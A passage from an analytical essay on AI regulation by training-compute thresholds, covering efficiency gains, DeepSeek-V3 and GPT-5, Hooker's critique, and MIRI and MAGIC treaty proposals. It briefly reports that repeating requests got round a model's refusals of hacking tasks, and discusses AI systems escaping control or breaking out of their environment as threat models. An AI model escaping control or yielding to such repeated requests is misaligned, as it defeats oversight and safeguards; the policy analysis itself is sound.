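To keep a threshold at the same level of ability, a regulator has to lower it at the rate a. If 10^25 operations corresponded to a worrying ability in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026 at the threefold annual rate, or to 4.6 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. The second figure is below the 10^23 operations that the European Commission treats as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The heavier duties for models with systemic risk would then apply to practically every general-purpose model on the EU market.

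Many small developers could afford to train such models. At Heim and Koessler's low rental price, 3.7 × 10^23 operations cost about $260,000. A rule that kept covering every model with a given dangerous ability would therefore extend well beyond the frontier, to start-ups and university groups that had no part in creating the danger.

A regulator who wants to keep the burden constant has to raise the threshold instead. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that keeps pace with them rises from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 operations in three years. By then, at the threefold rate, the original ability needs only 3.7 × 10^23 operations, about 1,700 times less than the new threshold. The regulator would still see the newest abilities first, but it would no longer hear about most of the models with an ability it once considered dangerous enough to watch, even though many more people could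 now train them.

Besides efficiency, Heim and Koessler count an increase in the number or skill of people who want to misuse AI as a reason to lower the threshold. But they expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless. They say that raising a threshold only to save costs for developers and regulators means accepting more risk.

Defences can also change what counts as dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps companies repair the flaws first. If better methods cut the compute needed for an ability threefold a year, but each year society also learns to cope with models that would previously have taken three times as much compute, the compute threshold can stay where it is.

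For this reason, Heim and Koessler describe the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how quickly a regulator might need to lower the threshold. That holds if defences improve or stay the same. If attackers become more numerous or gain more from AI than defenders do, less capable models could become worrying, and the threshold might have to fall faster than the rate of algorithmic progress.

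Regulators can review their thresholds without precise measurements of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change, and more often if progress speeds up. That schedule would be demanding for the European Commission, which had not changed its threshold three years after the number was drafted.

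The dilemma is less severe if the compute threshold is only a first filter, because a regulator could then require a short notice for models above a low threshold and impose expensive duties only above a higher one. The regulator would still have to inspect many more models or find another way to decide which notices to follow up.

Enforcement also gets harder as the threshold falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that authorities would have to monitor more computing hardware over time, or monitor a lot of it from the start. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could move to small, unmonitored clusters. Some treaty proposals nevertheless include caps that fall over time.

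### Effective compute as a legal measure

A threshold set in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for gains in efficiency, would automatically lower the amount of training compute it allows as efficiency improves. It would cover the same small developers as if officials had lowered the threshold themselves, but officials would have no chance to consider whether better defences had made the change unnecessary.

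The result would also depend on which estimate of progress the regulator adopted. Take a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations in 2026, under a threshold of 10^25 effective operations with 2023 as the reference year:

- At twofold a year, the model has 5 × 10^23 × 8 = 4 × 10^24 effective operations and is below the line.
- At threefold a year, it has 5 × 10^23 × 27 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 and is above it.
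- At sixfold a year, it has 5 × 10^23 × 216 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 and is more than ten times above it.

All three rates are within the range of published estimates, so a developer facing expensive duties would have good grounds to challenge whichever one the regulator chose.

The regulator could instead calculate each model's gain separately by comparing its performance with that of older models. Heim and Koessler point out that the regulator would then have to choose a performance measure. Prediction error is easier to measure, while scores on practical tests are more closely related to the risks but easier to manipulate. The result also depends on whether evaluators test a model before or after post-training.

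Like any test of ability, this calculation could only be done once the model exists. Publishing the figures could also reveal how efficient a company's secret methods are. If the regulator has to test every model anyway, it could base the threshold directly on the test results.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against the old LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the modern design needs half the transformer's compute at every size. Both results are correct, but they would lead to very different legal thresholds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* acknowledges that the gain may be too large to have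 any practical meaning for an ability that older methods could hardly have achieved with any amount of compute.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising for research and already useful inside companies, which can use it to compare their own models and decide when to run safety tests. They imagine it could one day resemble GDP per capita, with an agreed basket of tests in place of a basket of goods. Ho and colleagues' combined scale of 38 tests is a step towards such a basket. But a law would also need a reliable way to convert scores on that scale into compute, and Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly change in the compute needed for a given ability range from none to 50-fold.

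## DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5: testing the link between training compute and ability

A compute threshold can pick out the more capable models only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The rates in the previous section describe how that relationship changes on average, but a law applies to individual models, and two of them fit the assumption badly. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, rivalled the leading models with very little compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor.

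### DeepSeek-V3 below both thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that splits most of the parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for dense transformers also works here if P includes only the active parameters:

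C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US one. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, but that total would include operations the chips never performed.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s and cost about $5.5 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.66 million for the main run, so the later stages together added less than 5%.

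In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and coding, before either model had any post-training. Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute to train Llama. The EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities therefore applied to Llama but not to V3, although V3 was apparently the better model. The European Commission could still have designated V3 individually.

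### The open-weight models of 2026

V3 is now an old model, but its successors and rivals have kept the pattern going. A table that Epoch AI published with a May 2026 analysis lists training compute beside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. These are some of the models for which it gives both:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Position |
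|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Above the EU line |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Above both lines |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Above the EU line |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Below both |
| GLM-4.7 (open) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 | Below both |
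| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Below both |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly 86 times less compute. The scores have wide, overlapping margins of error, and so do the compute figures. But even if Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is ten times too low, the model would still be below the US threshold, while Grok 4 is probably above it.

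There is less evidence for later open-weight models. Epoch AI's table gives no compute estimates for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, has the estimate mentioned earlier, just below the EU threshold. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4.

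K3's total size alone doesn't determine its training compute. If it used 60 billion parameters per token, it would pass the EU threshold after training on about 28 trillion tokens. K3 may well be above that threshold. Late in 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the most capable open-weight models, again without compute figures. The leading open-weight models of early 2026 were probably below both thresholds, but nobody has shown that the leading ones at the end of the year were too.

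### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* by the AI news site Transformer. But OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

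Changes in post-training explain this. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that once needed to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

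OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and specially prepared training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI thinks this led OpenAI to scale up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and release the result.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may be on opposite sides of the US threshold. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow says GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^26 operations if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though this could be wrong by a factor of thirty. On these figures, California's SB 53 would classify GPT-4.5 as a frontier model but not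 the more capable GPT-5.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pre-training after eight. Further growth would then require a much larger total compute budget, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented this growth. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction without a public compute estimate.

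OpenAI's total use of compute grew even as its flagship model took less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, mostly on experiments rather than final training runs. A rule based on a company's spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would have reflected this growth, which a rule based on each model's training compute missed.

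### Ability that the training total misses

Reinforcement learning counts toward the training total under the EU and state laws. But the total understates its effect because, at least in 2025, an operation used for reinforcement learning increased a model's ability more than one used for pre-training. Other ways to improve a model add little or nothing to the total.

A user can run the model for longer. It can reason through more steps, or make many attempts and keep the best one. The UK's AI Security Institute lets a model use up to 100 million tokens in one simulated attack on a company network, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's design, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to roughly:

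C_use ≈ 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than 1/400,000 of V3's training compute, so a user can do many such runs, none of which count toward a training-compute threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that people could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it, which would undermine the use of such thresholds.

The same paper points out that performance levels off as a model uses more computation per answer, and that a model like GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times as much. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step attack, then got no further however much more computation it used. AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

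Lawmakers could try to count the computation used to run a model, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know before release whether it would be above the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a law might also cover some systems above a lower training threshold. That would bring in more models without measuring how people use them.

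Distillation also leaves much of the computation behind a model's abilities out of its total. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a small "student" model that is nearly as capable as its "teacher" but takes fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU counts the computation used to generate the student's training text, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. A student with a total of 6 × 10^24 operations could therefore have learned from a teacher that took 5 × 10^26. As Fenwick notes, the EU could still classify such a student on other evidence, but the American state laws have no such alternative.

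### Hooker's critique and the replies

The best-known case against compute thresholds predates most of this evidence. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also objected that neither the US nor the EU had explained its choice of threshold.

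Hooker's main evidence was the success of small models. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best average score of a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributed such results to better data, distillation and post-training. She also pointed to techniques that add little training compute but may make a model more dangerous. For example, a user could connect the model to a search system or give it a long document with sensitive biological data.

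Hooker also doubted that anyone could say how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models and don't reliably predict particular abilities. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have not. A compute threshold also treats two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

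She proposed scrutinising the models that rank in the top 5–10% each year on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific dangers that worry governments. The threshold would adjust automatically, like the EU's poverty-risk threshold, which is set at 60% of median income. Specialised models could have their own rankings.

Heim and Koessler, who see thresholds only as a first filter, replied that the essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise says compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that requiring registration of a system does little harm, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

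Shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds as a way to catch dangers that the next models might pose but existing ones did not. It argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and that instead testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups. It suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, which regulators could raise if the models above it proved harmless.

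### How the arguments have held up

That suggestion would have missed GPT-5, its first test. In late 2024 a regulator might reasonably have expected GPT-5 to use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, and set the threshold at ten times GPT-4's total, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a third of that. Transformer anticipated the problem and suggested also covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause would have covered GPT-5, but applying it requires testing a model's abilities, and the threshold was supposed to determine which models need testing.

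Heim and Koessler were too confident about post-training. They advised leaving its compute out of the total because it added at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. DeepSeek-V3 stayed within that figure, but its successor R1 already exceeded it on the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, and reinforcement learning has grown since. Heim and Koessler also expected any break in the link between compute and risk to come gradually, "over an extended period". But if Epoch AI is right, the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell tenfold in about a year, a drop as large as the gap between the EU and US thresholds.

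Hooker was right about the direction of change, though some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She mostly compared models by parameter count, but developers can make up for a model's small size by training it on more text, which takes more compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. So small models have caught up partly because developers trained them with more compute than their size suggests.

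More compute also still improves models when other things are equal. Within eight months of 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, built with similar methods and ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Tmychow used them to estimate how much a tenfold increase in pre-training compute should have improved on GPT-4, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because other ways to improve a model had become much cheaper. Training compute is therefore a reasonable guide to ability among models built at the same time and in the same way, but a legal threshold has to compare models from different companies and years.

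A capable model that falls below the threshold never reaches the second stage. This weakens the defence that a threshold is only a first filter, as it did for biological models. DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps GPT-5 are examples of this mistake, which was critics' main concern about thresholds.

Hooker's own proposal would do better at this, because a model as capable as GPT-5 would rank near the top however its developer trained it. But the ranking requires test results for many models, which is the burden Transformer warned about. The number covered would also depend on how many models developers release. The top 5% would be 20 models out of 400, or 100 out of 2,000. A percentile also always selects some models, so if the index included general performance, as Hooker suggests it might, the rule would cover the leading general models every year, even when none was dangerous.

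### A lead of a few months

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with around three months in October 2025. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The developers trailing the leaders work with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

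Suppose that only the first developer to reach a new ability trains above the threshold, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Four months later, another company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, trained with 6 × 10^24. The regulator hears about only the first model, but it still gets an early warning, which comes sooner if the developer has to report the run before training begins. If training takes three months and testing takes two, the government would then have about nine months before the open-weight model appears. That may be enough time to fix software flaws or warn hospitals.

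A duty to add safeguards achieves less. The first developer can block dangerous requests and ban users, but people can download the later model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but that repeating the request got round the refusals. Strict duties for the first developer would therefore provide a few months of protection. To extend that protection, a government would have to apply the duties to later developers too, through a threshold perhaps fifty times lower or a direct test of ability.

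The true lag may be longer than four months. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

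Even so, the followers are already capable enough to matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks while the fixes were public but not yet in the released version of the browser. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Dangerous cyber ability in general models

Models' hacking abilities also provide the best evidence for regulating by generality. AISI has tested these abilities since 2023, and the most capable models have consistently been closed. Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it has recorded. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. All three are general models from leading developers, so a law limited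 to models built for hacking would have missed them. Lawmakers could have covered them by regulating the most capable general models, without having to predict which danger would come first.

In biology, small specialised tools can do things that general models can't. Cybersecurity is different because the relevant skills are largely those of a good programmer who can carry out a long plan, and every leading developer is trying to improve those skills in its general models for ordinary customers. A regulator concerned only with dangerous hacking models would therefore still have to examine general models.

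This supports broad scope more than it supports a compute threshold. Nobody appears to have published a training-compute estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models of 2026. Their developers' budgets make very large training runs likely, but most of that money goes to experiments and serving customers, and GPT-5 showed that a leading model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. Only the developers know which of these models used more than 10^26 operations in training, so outsiders can't use the most alarming models of 2026 to show that the US threshold is in the right place.

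The federal government's current arrangement doesn't depend on how closely training compute tracks ability. Under a voluntary White House framework, officials review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the framework had so far not included open-weight models. That leaves out GLM-5.3 and the other open-weight models that reproduce the leading models' abilities a few months later, and nobody can withdraw these models once their weights are released.

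## Treaty proposals that cap all training above a line

Existing laws on training compute require reports, tests or safety plans, but they let a developer train as large a model as it can afford. Since 2023, researchers who fear that AI could cause human extinction have proposed treaties that would ban training above a compute threshold. When these proposals specify a threshold, it is well below the compute used to train frontier models, so the ban would stop every leading developer from training them. No government has adopted such a treaty.

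### One institution with the sole right to train

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Member countries would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They would require cloud companies to block training runs above that limit and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that didn't join.

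Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations, based on the compute that frontier models were using. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months before the proposal, took about 21 times as much. The consortium would therefore have taken over the training of frontier models on its first day, along with much of the training of less advanced models. Few organisations would have been affected at first, since Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that probably about 30 could gather enough compute to train a leading model.

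Hausenloy and colleagues worry about a general system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and escapes their control. They argue that testing a finished model is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly while still in training. Governments control biological weapons before anyone engineers one, and Hausenloy and colleagues want the same approach to AI. They also doubt that anyone can state the limits of a model built with current methods, because some abilities become evident only after millions of people have used it. The consortium would therefore begin with models about as capable as existing ones, redesign them to be safer, and build stronger models only after proving these safe.

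Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, combine this laboratory with a global cap on compute. They also drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), which they describe as a moratorium on "dangerous AI development". Because the treaty caps compute, it in practice defines dangerous development as large training runs.

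If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, the exempted international consortium could lose control of it as easily as a company could. The consortium would have no competitors, so it would not be under pressure to hurry and could stop when its researchers were unsure. But they would still need to recognise when a model was unsafe.

### A ban without an exempt laboratory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that gives no laboratory a standing right to exceed the cap. The treaty would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

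| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The cap is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the US one. DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the cap allows. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, so the approval requirement would begin at runs costing roughly $10,000, which many university groups could afford.

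The proposals limit older models separately because governments can't recall weights that have already been downloaded, but might be able to prevent large modifications. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Small adaptations would need no approval. The French-law version of Llama 3.1 405B described earlier, for example, would take about 4.9 × 10^21 operations. But if the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite is right, DeepSeek used roughly 8 × 10^23 operations to post-train R1, eight times the limit.

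The treaty defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article II provides that any unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a speech transcription model without permission would be legally assumed to be trying to build ASI. Providers can contest the EU's presumption, but under the MIRI draft the company would have to obtain an exemption before it started training.

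### From extinction to a limit on operations

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. But evaluators can measure a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then it might be impossible to contain. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train artificial superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research on its own. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake.

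This argument supports having a limit but doesn't determine the number, since the same ignorance could justify 10^23 or 10^22. MIRI admits that 10^24 is a gamble and that a cap set too low would give up a great deal of value. Its choice depends on how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, and point out that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. Someone who put the chance at one in a million, or who expected plenty of warning before models became dangerous, could accept the whole argument about measurement and still reject the cap.

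MIRI's draft treaty and the MAGIC proposal deliberately cover all frontier training because they treat a sufficiently capable general system as itself the danger. For a rule about biological weapons or cyberattacks, a model's breadth is at most a sign of danger. The limit still covers far more than the systems it is meant to prevent. When MIRI wrote its draft, Grok 4 had used about 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow, and MIRI believed that current frontier models were not yet dangerous in this way.

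The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan starts from what AIs are able to do. Its conditions include no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. Unlike the rule against breaking out, which targets a particular danger, the limit on general intelligence restricts a model's breadth of ability, even if the model has never shown any harmful behaviour.

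The MIRI treaty would also let people keep using models that predate it, whatever their size. If it were signed today, it would not by itself stop anyone from using GPT-6 Astra, which is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Scher and colleagues wrote that once an AI could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control use as well as training, and they wanted a treaty before that happened. A treaty signed after that point would need much more intrusive monitoring, or it would ban harmless new models while dangerous older ones stayed in use.

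### Why the cap has to fall unless research stops

As the compute needed for a given ability falls, the cap has to fall at the same rate, or it will allow more capable models every year. The table applies threefold and sixfold yearly gains in efficiency to the MIRI cap. It also shows how long each run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

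| Years | Cap at threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | Cap at sixfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2 hours |

At the threefold rate, the cap would reach 10^23 operations, the EU's rough line for general-purpose models, after about 25 months. The ban would then cover nearly every new model of that kind. At the sixfold rate, the cap would reach that line after about 15 months, and within three years it would fall into the range where MIRI's draft now requires no approval.

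Scher and colleagues calculate that the limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to fall threefold a year, from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if it were feasible. The calculation depends on small training runs benefiting from better methods as much as large ones do, which is uncertain.

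Hausenloy and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold as methods improve, and concede that a compute limit may stop working altogether once advanced models are small and cheap to train. Scher and colleagues instead try to stop methods from improving. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady annual gain, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start, and a cap on large runs would not cover it.

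Some of the efficiency gains would come before the treaty took effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after publication. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 operations would by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 did at publication. If it rose sixfold each year, the same run would achieve what 6 to 36 × 10^24 did. The upper end of either range is more than Kimi K2.5 used in January 2026 to score about the same as Grok 4. MIRI set the cap below the frontier partly to allow for such gains, but two years of fast gains could use up most of the margin.

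### What researchers could no longer do

The treaty would restrict methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict techniques for spreading training across unmonitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. An international technical body would class each topic as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research, and people could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

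Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they try to keep the limits narrow. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. But many methods improve both specialised and general models. A technique that halves the cost of training a medical language model may do the same for a general one, and the technical body would have to decide how to classify it.

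They also think enforcement is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors would check that developers used only methods on an approved list. A new method in the code would be evidence of prohibited research.

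Secret work that needed the fewest resources would be the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few people and common hardware. Free-speech protections might also be an obstacle. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates free speech. In 1979 the government dropped a case that might have decided the question.

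If a research ban worked, governments would not have to lower the cap towards the amount of compute available to ordinary computers and small laboratories. But they would have to control what specialists may study, including specialists who never train a large model. If the ban only partly worked, governments would have to both lower the cap and restrict research.

### Exemptions for narrow models

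Hausenloy and colleagues write that narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unaffected. This applies only to small ones, because the moratorium is based solely on compute, and some specialised models, such as the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2, took more than 10^24 operations to train. The consortium could train such models itself, and its founders expect such scientific work to be its first product. Other developers would need an exemption, which the proposal does not describe.

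The MIRI draft lets the technical body approve runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These exemptions allow a judgement about danger to override the operation count. They require people to trust the director-general's judgement, since a developer could present a general model as a medical one. They also require rival governments to treat each other fairly. Each member of the executive council can veto the technical body's decisions, so China and the United States could block each other's medical projects for reasons unrelated to safety.

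### Who would control advanced AI

A successful consortium would control the most valuable technology in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its general systems to eventually automate a large share of the work people now do. They propose open membership and a fair division of the benefits among member countries. Miotti and Wasil promise "democratic oversight". But for security, the consortium would limit who could take part in its most advanced research and vet results before sharing them, even with members. Its scientists would face imprisonment for leaks and could not do similar work after leaving. Most members could do little to check what the laboratory was doing, and the proposal describes no voting system or court to help them. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention an alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership, which would spread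 control but be harder to secure.

The MIRI treaty would give most control to the United States and China, the initial members of its executive council. The technical body's director-general could change the compute limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. The two would therefore have to agree on each permanent cut in the cap, which is another reason to prefer a research ban to a cap that has to fall every year. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations and amend the treaty by itself.

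The draft contains safeguards against abuse:

- Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the technical body would log access to sensitive data.
- Governments would not get access to models that others had trained unless the owner agreed.
- Private companies could keep their data centres and chips.
- Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.
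- The council could dismiss the director-general, who would serve at most two four-year terms, and would hold a review conference every three years.

Several of these depend on the restraint of the two most powerful members. The technical body would have to pass all its information, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese verification teams. Only governments could bring formal disputes, so a company that failed to get approval for a training run would need its government to take up the case. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities that they credibly believed were being used to build ASI in violation of the treaty, including in countries that had never joined. The council would review such attacks, but it could not find against one of its own members without that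 member's consent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is worse because a private company would probably build ASI first and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument against doing nothing, at least if those people could control ASI at all. It is less convincing against a treaty with more council members, an independent court or lighter limits, which might reduce the danger without giving two governments so much power.

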